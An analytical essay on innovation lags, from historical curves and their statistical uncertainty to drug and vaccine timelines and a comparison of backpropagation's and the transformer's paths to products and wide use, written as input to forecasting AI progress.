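However, the floor of 6.7 years is still an assumption. Commercial development fell from 8 years to 5 between the last two periods, or about 2 percent a year, nearly as fast as incubation. This could be the start of a new decline. If commercial development had kept falling at that rate, it would take about one year by 2026, and the total lag would be about three years. The fall could also be noise in a small sample, in which case the floor stays somewhere between 5 and 8 years. Three averages are too few to tell which reading is right.

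The speed-up seems to have been weaker in the time from commercial introduction to wide use, which neither of Lynn's stages covers. According to the National Commission, Lynn found that technologies spread considerably faster between the wars than early in the century, but only slightly faster again after 1945. One would expect this pattern if the lag were nearing a floor. Mansfield saw even less of a speed-up. Among the 12 innovations he surveyed in four industries, half the firms in an industry had adopted an innovation between 1 and 15 years after its introduction.

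### How far one new case can fall from the curve

Even with the right curve, the slope is uncertain, and therefore so is whether lags shrank at all. It is also uncertain how far a single new case might fall from the curve. An estimate of how long one missing AI idea would take to mature needs to allow for both.

The household products can illustrate the method, because Kohli and colleagues give a date for every case. For a straight line, the standard error of the slope, which measures how much it would typically vary from sample to sample, is

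*s*/√Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

Here *s* is the typical size of a miss and *t̄* is the average invention year, which is 1937 for these products. The sum runs over all the products, so the slope becomes more certain with more cases and with cases spread over more years. For the 32 products, *s* is 5.8 years and the square root is 135, which gives a standard error of 0.043. The 95 percent range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimated slope of −0.054. This gives the earlier range of −0.14 to +0.03, which includes zero, the slope of a flat line.

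The fitted straight line reaches zero in about 2091. A line through the same average point with the steepest downward slope in the range would have reached zero in 1996. At the other end of the range, the lag grows and never reaches zero. A date for zero lag quoted without a range can therefore look like a finding, even though the data don't establish a decline.

The prediction interval, the range for a single new case, is wider. At 95 percent, it extends either side of the line by about twice

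*s*·√(1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)²/Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²)

where *n* is the number of cases and *t* is the new product's invention year. The 1 represents the scatter of individual products around the line. The 1/*n* represents uncertainty about the line's overall height, and the last term, which comes from uncertainty about the slope, grows as *t* moves away from the middle of the data. More cases reduce the second and third terms, but they never reduce the first.

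For a household product invented in 1972, the line gives a lag of 6.4 years. The average lag for products of that year probably lies between 2.7 and 10.1 years, but the prediction interval for one product runs from −6 to 19 years. Extending the line to a product invented in 2026 gives a lag of 3.5 years, with a prediction interval from −11 to 18 years.

The negative values arise because the method assumes lags scatter equally far above and below the line. Working with logarithms avoids them. With the electric knife excluded, the interval for a product of 1972 runs from about one year to 32 years. Neither version gives a useful prediction for a single product.

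Lynn's line looks far more precise than this, but the precision is misleading because the three points are averages, which hide the scatter of the individual innovations. The line passes within a tenth of a year of every point, so the standard formula puts its slope between −0.48 and −0.40 and the date it reaches zero between about 1982 and 1992. A proper estimate would need the 20 separate lags, but the Commission's report gives only averages.

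The 18 ideas in *How Is Science Done?* suggest how large that scatter might be. Videotape recorders took 6 years and instant coffee took 22, though people conceived of them only 16 years apart. A line fitted to all 18 lags typically misses by about ten years. If Lynn's innovations scattered that widely, and he had equal numbers in each period, the range for his slope would be about −0.66 to −0.22. His data would still show a real decline, unlike the household-product data, but the zero date could be anywhere from about 1968 to 2043. Each of his averages would have a standard error of nearly four years, more than enough to cover the misses of the curve with a ten-year floor. The prediction interval for one innovation would extend at least twenty years on either side of the line.

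Another small sample shows how much one case can affect the trend. *From Invention to Commercialization* (Klein, 1977) describes a study by the research institute Battelle of nine innovations, which took an average of 18 years from conception to realisation. The three completed since 1960 averaged 19 years, which implies an average of about 17.5 years for the six earlier ones. Battelle saw no evidence that the interval was getting shorter. But one of the three later innovations was the heart pacemaker, which took 32 years, the longest of the nine. The other two averaged 12.5 years, so without the pacemaker lags would seem to be falling.

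## Whether lag trends held on later data, and what stopped lags from vanishing

The best test of a fitted curve is to extend it and compare it with later data. Only one study seems to have done this directly for innovation. It used an interval not yet discussed, the time a new product is on sale before a rival arrives, which marketing researchers call the first mover's lead time. For example, the spreadsheet program VisiCalc went on sale in May 1979 and had a lead time of nine months before its first rival, SuperCalc, arrived.

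Lead times start at commercial introduction, so they leave out the years between invention and sale and mostly reflect how fast firms copy each other. A forecaster can't use them to estimate how long a new AI idea would take to mature. But they can help test whether extrapolating lag trends works, because a century-long decline in them has been checked against the next twenty years.

### Lead times after 1985

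*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured lead times for 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86. Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall mainly to knowledge and skills passing more easily between firms, which eroded the pioneer's cost advantage, and partly to the growth of markets.

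Poletti, Engelland and Ling, in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, tested whether the decline continued. They reviewed every new-product announcement in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1985 to 2004 and kept the products that three researchers unanimously judged new to the world. They then searched newspapers and trade journals for each product's first two imitators. Of the 630 new products, 423 had at least one imitator. The average lead time fell from 1.05 years for launches in 1985 and 1986 to 0.47 years for launches in 2004.

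The table compares these results with a straight line and an exponential curve drawn through Agarwal and Gort's two averages, with the averages placed at 1900 and the start of 1977.

| | 1985–86 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.1 years | −7.2 years |
| Exponential | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Actual average | 1.05 years | 0.47 years |

The straight line reaches zero at the end of 1985, when new products still faced no competitors for about a year. Poletti and colleagues date the 3.4-year average to 1980–84 instead, which delays the zero date only to 1992. The exponential predicts lead times that are too long, at about two and a half times the actual ones in 1985–86 and three times in 2004.

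Differences between the samples probably account for much of the error in the exponential. Agarwal and Gort chose historically important innovations, including patented drugs. Poletti and colleagues left out drugs and cars because publicity before launch made it hard to date a new product's arrival. Foods, drinks, tobacco, soaps and cosmetics make up 208 of their 423 pairs, and a rival can usually copy a new soap faster than a new drug. The drop from 3.4 years to about one is therefore weak evidence that copying suddenly sped up in the 1980s.

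### A match between different units

Poletti and colleagues acknowledge that the level didn't fit, but conclude that lead times kept falling at the same rate, because they found no significant difference between Agarwal and Gort's rate of −0.0293 a year and their own −0.031. However, the two numbers seem to be in different units.

The second number is the slope, in years per year, of a straight line that starts at 1.18 years and falls by 0.031 years, or about 11 days, with each later year of launch. If the first number were also in years per year, lead times would have fallen by only 2.3 years between 1900 and 1977, but they fell by almost 30. The first number makes sense only as a proportional rate, a fall of about 2.9 percent a year. The exponential curve through Agarwal and Gort's two averages falls at 2.95 percent a year, almost exactly the reported figure.

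When both periods are measured in the same units, the decline in lags slowed from about 0.38 years per year to 0.031, less than a tenth of its earlier pace, but its percentage rate rose from about 3 percent a year to about 4. The test that Poletti and colleagues ran therefore doesn't support their conclusion. A corrected test gives some support to a steady percentage decline but none to a straight-line decline.

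Despite this, Poletti and colleagues fitted a straight line to their own data. The line reaches zero in about 2023, or between 2020 and 2027 across the range they give for its slope. An exponential curve through their first and last averages gives a lead time of about ten weeks in 2026.

The last average may also be too low. Poletti and colleagues don't say whether they counted rivals that arrived after December 2004. If they did not, a product launched in July 2004 could enter the data only if a rival followed within six months. If launches were spread evenly over the year and all lead times above the sample's minimum of 91 days were equally common, this cut-off alone would produce an average of about 180 days for 2004, close to the reported 171. A cut-off would not explain the earlier decline, because the longest lead time in the sample was 625 days, so only launches after about April 2003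 would be affected.

The gap between the first imitator and the second is a better place to look for a lower limit. It averaged 108 days in the first two years of the study and 103 days in the last two, and Poletti and colleagues think it levelled off after about 1995. They judged this by eye from only 158 cases, so the evidence is suggestive at best. They think the gap stopped shrinking because a firm that has lost the race to be second to market gains little from hurrying and may prefer to spend the time improving its product.

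### Clean energy and mobile networks

Economists' estimates of adoption lags allow another test, which covers a period closer to the invention stage. Fink and colleagues studied 25 older technologies and added six more. An exponential fitted to the average lags of the 25 gives an expected lag for each of the six, which can be compared with the lag Fink and colleagues estimated.

| Technology | Start date | Expected lag | Estimated average lag |
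|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954 | 18 years | 56 years |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 14 years | 37 years |
| Wind power | 1978 | 13 years | 23 years |
| 2G | 1991 | 11 years | 8 years |
| 3G | 2001 | 10 years | 7 years |
| 4G | 2009 | 9 years | 2 years |

The mobile networks had shorter lags than the curve predicted, at least partly because their lags are measured from commercial launch. The clean energy technologies took about two to three times as long as predicted.

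The older data also lacked the three clean energy technologies because they arrived late. Adding the average lag to the start date puts the typical arrival of solar power and electric vehicles in 2010, and wind power in 2001. Comin and Hobijn's data stop in 2003, too early to measure most of the solar and electric vehicle lags. This cutoff, known as right-truncation, left out some slow technologies and partly explains why postwar inventions looked quick. The seven technologies in the older set invented between 1950 and 1983 have an average lag of 13 years, and adding the three clean energy technologies raises it to 21.

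The 37-year lag for electric vehicles is less certain than the other figures, because Fink and colleagues' counts of electric vehicles in each country begin in 2010 and nearly all the estimated arrivals fall within a few years of that date. Even so, mobile phones and personal computers had much shorter lags, each taking 14 years on average to reach a country, although they date from 1973 in these data, just as electric vehicles do.

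The evidence that lags fell faster after 1990 is weakest for the countries most relevant to AI. For advanced economies, Fink and colleagues estimate from only 12 observations that lags fell by 7 percent for each later year of invention. The margin of error is about as large as the estimate, so the lag may have stopped falling.

### Whether products spread faster after launch

A shorter wait before launch would not bring wide use much closer if products spread no faster afterward. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) examined how long 31 electrical household products sold in the United States between 1923 and 1996 took to go from 10 to 90 percent of the households that would ever own them. This took an estimated 13.8 years for a product that reached 5 percent of households in 1946, and 6.9 years for one that reached 5 percent in 1980.

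Products did spread faster, by about 2 percent a year, and a straight line through the two figures would have brought the interval from 10 to 90 percent down to zero by 2014. But rising purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of products on sale account for almost all the variation, leaving no separate trend over time. To extend the decline, a forecaster would need to predict those causes, and there is no reason to expect purchasing power to rise fast enough to bring the interval to zero.

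The measure also leaves out the slow start, because it begins only when a product has reached 5 percent of households. Television and mobile phones, which needed expensive networks, spread faster than other products after that point. Companies had already built much of the network by then, so any delay caused by infrastructure would mostly have come before the measurement began.

Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, note that sales of a new product typically stay very low before they take off, and that this period has ranged from a few years to several decades. Earlier research linked the takeoff to falling prices or to new firms entering the market, and Bayus and colleagues model the two as affecting each other. Lead times therefore have some relevance to wide use. If rivals arrive sooner and push prices down, the takeoff may come sooner too, although the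 product might not spread any faster afterwards.

### What keeps a lag above zero

Few of the causes of delay set a fixed minimum lag. Most delays can be shortened by spending money or accepting more risk, so it is useful for a forecaster to ask how much somebody would be willing to pay to shorten them.

Testing comes closest to a physical limit. If a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks over five years, researchers need five years to find out whether it does. They can recruit more patients to get a more precise answer, but observing ten thousand patients for six months won't reveal a side effect that takes three years to appear. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign, such as lower blood pressure, instead of the outcome itself. This saves time but risks approving a drug that improves the sign without helping patients.

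Official approval differs from other delays because governments decide how long it takes and what evidence it requires. Their decisions can lengthen a lag as well as shorten it. By commonly cited estimates, a new drug took about eight years from first synthesis to US approval in the 1960s, and about fourteen by the 1980s. One reason is that a 1962 law, passed after the thalidomide disaster, required firms to prove that their drugs worked as well as that they were safe, so firms had to run larger and longer trials. Drug lags rose during decades when many other lags seemed to be falling.

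The review later got faster. In 1992, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, to charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Within a decade, a typical review had fallen from more than two years to a little over one. The fees shortened the review, but it was a small part of the total delay, and abolishing it would still have left more than ten years of research and trials.

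### The COVID-19 vaccine

Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine shows how much shorter the whole process can become. Scientists published the virus's genome around 10 January 2020, and the British regulator authorised the vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. The mumps vaccine, long considered the fastest ever developed, took about four years in the 1960s.

Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps that firms normally do one after another. Companies prepared for mass production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and governments reduced the financial risk by ordering hundreds of millions of doses in advance. Trial phases overlapped, and regulators examined results as they came in. Investing this early would ordinarily be wasteful, since most of the money is lost if the vaccine fails, but in 2020 a delay of a few months would have done far more harm than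 losing that money.

Testing was also quicker because so many people were catching COVID-19. The main trial had more than 40,000 volunteers, and researchers needed only a few months to see enough cases in the placebo group. For a rare disease, a trial of the same size might have taken years.

Some waiting remained between the start of the main trial on 27 July 2020 and the FDA's authorisation of the vaccine on 11 December, 137 days later. Volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up after the second. These waits account for about 80 of the 137 days, and a larger budget would not have shortened them. The FDA could have accepted one month of follow-up, but it would have known less about side effects.

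However, eleven months is the lag from the genome to authorisation, and the technology behind the vaccine was much older. The vaccine carries messenger RNA, a molecule with instructions that cells use to make a protein. Researchers showed in 1990 that mouse muscle cells would make a protein after an injection of messenger RNA. Counted from then, the lag to the first authorised vaccine was thirty years. The eleven-month lag is evidence of how quickly people can adapt a nearly ready method, but poor evidence of how quickly they can make a new one work.

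### Factories, infrastructure and habits

Production can start sooner if someone pays for a factory before the product is proven, as the vaccine makers did. Building the factory and learning to run a new process reliably still take time. A firm that already has a suitable factory can avoid much of this delay, which is one reason variations on existing products often reach the market faster than entirely new ones.

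Infrastructure is similar on a larger scale. Fink and colleagues note that the car needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops as well as car factories. Money can speed up construction, but no single firm would receive all the benefits, so the work often waits for governments or for many firms to act together. Later products can use existing infrastructure. A 4G network could use many of the masts built for earlier networks, and ChatGPT reached people through computers and phones they already owned. Fink and colleagues report that it had about 500 million unique users a month by mid-2023, within a year of its release.

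Users' habits are harder to change quickly by spending money. A subsidy can persuade a factory owner to buy a new machine, but workers still have to learn to use it. Lower prices and simpler designs help, and a product that fits existing habits can avoid most of the delay. None of this sets a minimum lag that applies to every technology.

A floor estimated from ordinary products therefore includes a small amount of unavoidable waiting and a larger amount that nobody had enough reason to remove. It is a reasonable guide for products with ordinary rewards, but the lag could fall well below it for a technology that governments and firms are racing to develop. The vaccine suggests that this is much easier once the basic method has had decades of work.

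## Dating the intervals from backpropagation to deep learning and from the transformer to ChatGPT

A common argument for short AI lags compares the 26 years between the 1986 paper that made backpropagation famous and the 2012 ImageNet contest with the five and a half years between the transformer paper and ChatGPT. The lag seems to have shrunk almost fivefold. Both figures are correct, but the first interval ends at a research result and the second at a consumer product. When both intervals end at the same kind of event, the transformer's lag is usually still shorter, but the ratio ranges from about one to about twenty.

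### Fixing the events before counting

Backpropagation has at least four plausible start dates between 1970 and 1986 and four plausible end dates between 1989 and 2012, so an analyst who already knows the dates can choose a pair that gives a lag as short as 3 years or as long as 42. To limit this freedom, the analyst should state the start and end events in words before calculating anything, and should use the same kinds of events for backpropagation and the transformer. If several choices are defensible, the analyst should report the range of lags they give instead of picking one.

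These rules can't remove hindsight, since anyone who chooses the events today knows roughly how long the intervals will be. The range is the main protection, because it shows how much the result depends on the choice of events.

The two intervals also need to end at comparable but different events. If they ended at the same event, the later invention would always have the shorter lag. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT with backpropagation, so ChatGPT could serve as the end event for both backpropagation and the transformer. The lags would then be 36 years and 5.5 years, but only because the transformer is about 31 years younger.

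### Four start dates for backpropagation

The main advantage of backpropagation is speed. A computer could measure each connection's effect on the error by changing that connection slightly and running the network again, but a network with a million connections would need a million extra runs. Backpropagation needs only one backward pass. According to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), that pass takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once.

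Several people worked out this calculation independently. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces it to control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as a rocket, where specialists understood it by the 1960s. They were not training neural networks, though, and most histories start later. *Why are we living the age of AI applications right now?* (2025), for example, credits the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa with introducing backpropagation in 1970 and a 1986 paper with popularizing it.

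Linnainmaa was a master's student studying how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that the idea came to Linnainmaa one sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits his thesis with the first explicit and efficient version of the method, along with computer code, but notes that the thesis did not mention neural networks. The thesis was in Finnish, and Liu, in *Backstory of backpropagation*, judges that Linnainmaa has "priority but no paternity", because the people who later trained neural networks did not get the method from him.

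Paul Werbos came closer to the modern use in his 1974 Harvard dissertation about prediction in the social sciences, which described the method in general terms and included a preliminary discussion of neural networks. Liu reports that Werbos developed the algorithm in 1971 and struggled to publish it until about 1982. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* gives 1981 as the year Werbos first described an efficient application to neural networks.

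In October 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a short paper on backpropagation in *Nature*. Hinton acknowledged in a 2018 interview, quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), that many people had invented backpropagation before them. He thought their contribution was to show that it could make a network learn useful representations. In one of their experiments, a small network learned to complete statements about the members of two family trees. Some units in its middle layers came to respond to a person's generation or branch of the family, although nobody had programmed those categories into it.

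These four dates refer to different inventions. Linnainmaa found a fast way to compute derivatives, Werbos applied it to neural networks, and Rumelhart and colleagues showed that networks trained this way learn useful features on their own. The best start date is 1981 if the invention is training a neural network by backpropagation, but 1986 if it also includes evidence that the training produces useful results. Most comparisons, including the matched one below, use 1986 because later researchers built on that year's paper.

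Starting in 1986 leaves out the years when the idea behind backpropagation existed but hardly anyone noticed it. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* recounts that David Parker reinvented the method in 1985, and that Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker came across it. If AI now lacks one idea, that idea may already be in a thesis nobody has read. In that case the lag from 1970 would be the better precedent, and part of the missing idea's own lag would already have passed.

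### From backpropagation to products and to ImageNet

The first products came well before 2012. In the late 1980s, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was developing an airport scanner that directed neutrons at luggage to detect explosives. *Detection of explosives in checked airline baggage using an artificial neural system* (Shea and Lin, 1989) reports that a neural network outperformed the standard statistical technique over a substantial range on data from field tests of a prototype. According to COMAP's *Neural Networks*, SAIC turned to a backpropagation network because a deadline was approaching on its contract with the US aviation regulator, and it delivered on time.

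If SAIC's customer received scanners containing the network in 1989, the lag from the *Nature* paper to commercial introduction was about three years. That delivery is uncertain, because Shea and Lin describe a test on a prototype's data rather than a sale.

The evidence is better for Falcon, a system that checks card payments for fraud as they happen. *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, published by Falcon's current owner, FICO, describes the system as based on a neural network and dates its introduction to 1992. Falcon's developers almost certainly used backpropagation, by far the most common way to train neural networks in the 1990s. That makes the lag about six years.

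The best-documented early product is a cheque reader from AT&T. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) explains that banks considered such a machine worth buying once it could read half of all cheques with an error rate below 1 percent, leaving the rest to human operators. AT&T's was one of the first to reach that level on a realistic mixture of business and personal cheques. In 1995, independent testers found that it outperformed the other commercial systems. Several US banks used it from June 1996, 9.7 years after the *Nature* paper, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

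The date of wide use depends on the field. Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *A Decade of Neural Networks*, the proceedings of a 1994 workshop, described the technology as being at a crossroads after ten years of renewed research, with the scope of its practical use still unsettled. But in 1998, LeCun and colleagues wrote that a large proportion of modern commercial systems for reading printed or handwritten characters used networks trained by backpropagation. Wide use in character recognition therefore arguably took about 12 years.

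For recognising objects in photographs, the interval from backpropagation to deep learning ended in 2012, when AlexNet won that year's ImageNet contest. Alex Krizhevsky, a student in Toronto, built the network with Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right label about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years, nearly all the leading entries were deep networks, so AlexNet's win is a good date for when image researchers changed their standard method.

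The table gives the lag in years for each combination of start and end event.

| Start event | Airport scanner, 1989 | Falcon, 1992 | Cheque reader, 1996 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970 | 19 | 22 | 26 | 42 |
| Werbos's dissertation, 1974 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 38 |
| Werbos's application to neural networks, 1981 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 31 |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

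The interval from the Finnish thesis to the cheque reader and the interval from the *Nature* paper to AlexNet were both 26 years. Two people could therefore both say that backpropagation took 26 years and mean intervals that overlap by only a decade.

### From the transformer to Search, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The transformer has fewer possible start dates than backpropagation. Google researchers published it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. The main alternative is September 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced the kind of attention the title refers to.

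Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, which worked badly for long sentences. Attention let a network weight each of the original words by how much it mattered for the next word of the translation. Unlike the transformer, these early networks with attention still processed text one word at a time.

Measuring from the 2014 attention paper adds 2.8 years to every transformer interval, making the lag to ChatGPT 8.2 years. But if attention is the invention, the first product to use it need not be a transformer. Google began using a network with attention in its translation service in the autumn of 2016, two years after the paper. The lag to commercial introduction is therefore about as short from 2014 as from 2017.

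The choice of start date should also be consistent across the two cases. Attention was a component of the transformer, much as Linnainmaa's calculation was a component of what Rumelhart and colleagues demonstrated. An analyst who dates the transformer from 2014 should therefore date backpropagation from 1970. The intervals are then 42 years from backpropagation to AlexNet and 8.2 years from the transformer to ChatGPT, a ratio of about five, which is almost the same as with the later start dates. June 2017 is the better match for October 1986, because each is the date of a paper that presented a complete method that later researchers used directly.

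The first major transformer product was an improvement to Google's existing search engine. Google released BERT, a transformer that learns from large amounts of text by filling in missing words, in October 2018 and added it to search a year later. Abril (2019), in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*, reported the launch on 25 October 2019, beginning with searches in English in the United States.

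Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* announced the use of BERT, a transformer model, in search 2.4 years after the transformer paper. Google expected BERT to help with one in ten US searches in English. For example, when somebody asked whether a traveller from Brazil to the US needs a visa, the old system overlooked the word "to" and returned pages for US citizens going to Brazil. Using BERT in search was a commercial use because Google earns money from advertisements next to the results. A less publicised product may have used a transformer earlier.

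A product built around a transformer followed on 11 June 2020, almost exactly three years after the transformer paper. OpenAI (2020) announced an application programming interface (API) through which other companies could use GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, in their own software. OpenAI described the API as a commercial product, but The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that it would start as a free two-month trial for selected users. An analyst who requires a commercial agreement could instead use 22 September, 3.3 years after the paper, when OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft.

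Use of the API grew quickly, though mostly out of public view. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using it, producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, 5.5 years after the transformer paper. OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a "research preview", and The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* quotes co-founder Sam Altman calling it an "early demo of what's possible". Neither the price nor these descriptions suggest a mature product. OpenAI began selling a subscription the following February. But the transformer had been in commercial use for three years by then, and ChatGPT's tens of millions of users make its release a sensible date for when the technology gained a mass market of its own.

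### The ratio when the events match

Wide use can mean either adoption as a standard method or adoption by a mass market. The common comparison uses the first meaning for backpropagation and the second for the transformer. The table below gives the lags from each invention to commercial introduction and to wide use, with the event used to date each one.

| Invention | Commercial introduction | Wide use |
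|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, from October 1986 | 3 years (airport scanner), 6 (Falcon) or 10 (cheque reader) | 12 years (character recognition), 26 (image recognition research) or 27 (consumer photo search) |
| Transformer, from June 2017 | 2.4 years (Google Search), 3.0 (GPT-3 API) or 3.3 (licence to Microsoft) | 1.3 years (language research), 2.4 (Google Search) or 5.5 (ChatGPT) |

Google released the photo search in 2013. It used a network based on AlexNet's design to let people search their own pictures for things like "sunset" without labelling them first. The 1.3-year interval for language research ends with the release of BERT in October 2018. BERT set records on a range of language tests and quickly changed how language researchers worked, much as AlexNet had done for images.

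The best-documented commercial products are the cheque reader, with a lag of 9.7 years, and the GPT-3 API, with a lag of 3.0 years. The ratio between them is 3.2. But Falcon was on the market four years before the cheque reader. The earliest well-documented commercial uses of the two inventions are Falcon and BERT in Google Search, and their lags give a ratio of about 2.5. If SAIC sold its scanner with the neural network in 1989, the ratio falls to roughly one, meaning there was hardly any speed-up.

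The gap between the two intervals is much larger when they are measured to wide use. Image researchers changed their standard method 26 years after the backpropagation paper, and language researchers changed theirs 1.3 years after the transformer paper, a ratio of 20. Measuring backpropagation's interval to its use in character recognition instead lowers the ratio to about nine. For mass-market products, the ratio is about five, with photo search arriving 27 years after the backpropagation paper and ChatGPT 5.5 years after the transformer paper.

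The familiar fivefold ratio is roughly right for consumer products, but only because Google built one from AlexNet's design within a year. The ratio overstates how much the lag from an AI idea to a product of any kind has shortened. That lag shortened by a factor of one to four, or by about seven years at most, whereas the lag to a mass-market product shortened by more than twenty years.

It is fairly clear that the lag to wide use was shorter for the transformer than for backpropagation, since every backpropagation lag in that column is more than twice the longest transformer lag. It is less clear that the lag to commercial introduction was shorter, because that depends on what was inside one airport scanner. Two inventions can't establish a trend in either column, because a line fits any two points exactly.

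### Whether the two inventions are comparable

Even if both intervals are measured between comparable events, the two inventions may be too different to compare. When the transformer appeared, neural networks were already the leading method for machine translation, and large companies had bought the chips, collected the text and hired the researchers. The transformer beat the best existing systems on a standard translation test in the paper that introduced it. Backpropagation had none of these advantages in 1986. On this view, the transformer improved an existing paradigm, while backpropagation had to help found one. If AI still needs a new paradigm, that paradigm's lag might be closer to backpropagation's.

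There is good evidence for this difference. In the 2018 interview, Hinton recalled that the 1986 results interested psychologists first and AI researchers only "eventually". LeCun and colleagues list several things that people had to learn before they took this kind of training seriously. One worry was that training would get stuck at a poor solution that no small change could improve, even though a much better one existed. This was not a major problem in practice, but researchers became confident of that only by training networks and seeing them work. By 2017, Google already accepted that neural networks could learn.

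One reply is that neither idea was complete when it was published. Backpropagation needed network designs suited to images, faster computers and far more data before it could win the ImageNet contest. The transformer also needed later ideas and greater scale. BERT required a way to train a transformer on ordinary text before adapting it to particular tasks, and Google needed new specialised chips to run some of the resulting models in its search engine.

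OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote both sides of example conversations for the model to imitate. They then ranked alternative answers from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scored highly. Very little of this was in the 2017 paper, so the five and a half years include much invention as well as product development.

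This reply shows that the transformer was still incomplete when it was introduced, but the two cases still differ. The people who developed the transformer's missing parts were already experts in deep learning, and many worked for companies already committed to it. A much smaller community had to develop backpropagation's missing parts, and it did some of that work when other methods were more popular.

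The early products answer the objection better. Firms sold backpropagation networks for narrow tasks long before most AI researchers accepted them. To buy a cheque reader, a bank only needed to know that the machine could read half its cheques with few enough mistakes. An idea can therefore be introduced commercially within about ten years, and perhaps within three, without belonging to an established paradigm.

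The objection has more force for wide use, which required researchers and companies to give up methods they already had. The lag to wide use also matters more for transformative AI, because a few specialised products would not bring it about. Someone who expects the missing idea to add to today's deep learning can reasonably treat the transformer's 5.5 years as a precedent, but should give that figure much less weight if they expect the idea to replace deep learning. Even then, the replacement might still be able to use the chips and money that deep learning has attracted.

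## Building a wider sample of AI ideas and comparing it with the fitted curves

Two inventions are too few to compare AI with the twentieth-century curves. In the 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross dated six AI advances and the algorithms behind them. The advances came 18 years after their algorithms on average, and the lags grew longer over time. Other lists of AI ideas show lags shrinking to zero. Both patterns come largely from how people picked the ideas, so a forecaster has to account for that selection before comparing AI with any curve.

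### Six ideas that began together and 24 that ended together

Wissner-Gross traced each of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years to its main algorithm and main dataset.

| Advance | Main algorithm | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess win over Garry Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search, 1983 | 14 | 6 |
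| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation, 1988 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson's *Jeopardy!* win, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's object recognition, 2014 | Convolutional network, 1989 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 | 23 | 2 |

The average lag was 18.2 years from the algorithm and 2.7 years from the dataset. This gap led Wissner-Gross to suspect that AI had lacked data more than algorithms. He thought the algorithms for passing standardised exams or writing long compositions might already exist. The programs that later did these things were transformers, which nobody had published when he wrote.

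These lags end at a research result or a public contest, so they can be compared with the 26 years from backpropagation to AlexNet, but not with lags that end at a first sale.

A line fitted to the six algorithm lags rises by 0.6 years for each year later that the advance occurred. This doesn't mean AI was slowing down, because the advances span 21 years while all six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992. If the algorithms had all appeared in the same year, each lag would be the time from that year to the advance, and the line would rise by one year per year. Because the list starts from famous results, it also leaves out every algorithm that never produced one.

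Plotting the lags against the algorithm's year doesn't help much, because the slope depends heavily on which algorithm counts as the main one. GoogLeNet descended from the convolutional networks of 1989, but it also built on AlexNet, which was two years old. The fitted line rises by 1.3 years per year if GoogLeNet's lag is counted from the 1989 networks, but falls by 0.4 if it is counted from AlexNet.

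A much newer list has the opposite problem. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 ideas that went into training two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and gives the date each idea was first published. Meta used 24 of them. The median lag from an idea's publication to Meta's report on Llama 3, published on 23 July 2024, was 3.4 years. The longest was 8.9 years, for byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces that a model can process.

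All 24 lags end on the same day, so an idea invented one year later has a lag exactly one year shorter. The fitted line therefore reaches zero on the day of the report, no matter how quickly Meta adopted new ideas. The same exercise with a model from 2034 would show lags reaching zero in 2034. The median lag also overstates the time to first use, because Llama 3 built on two earlier Llama models that already contained some of these ideas.

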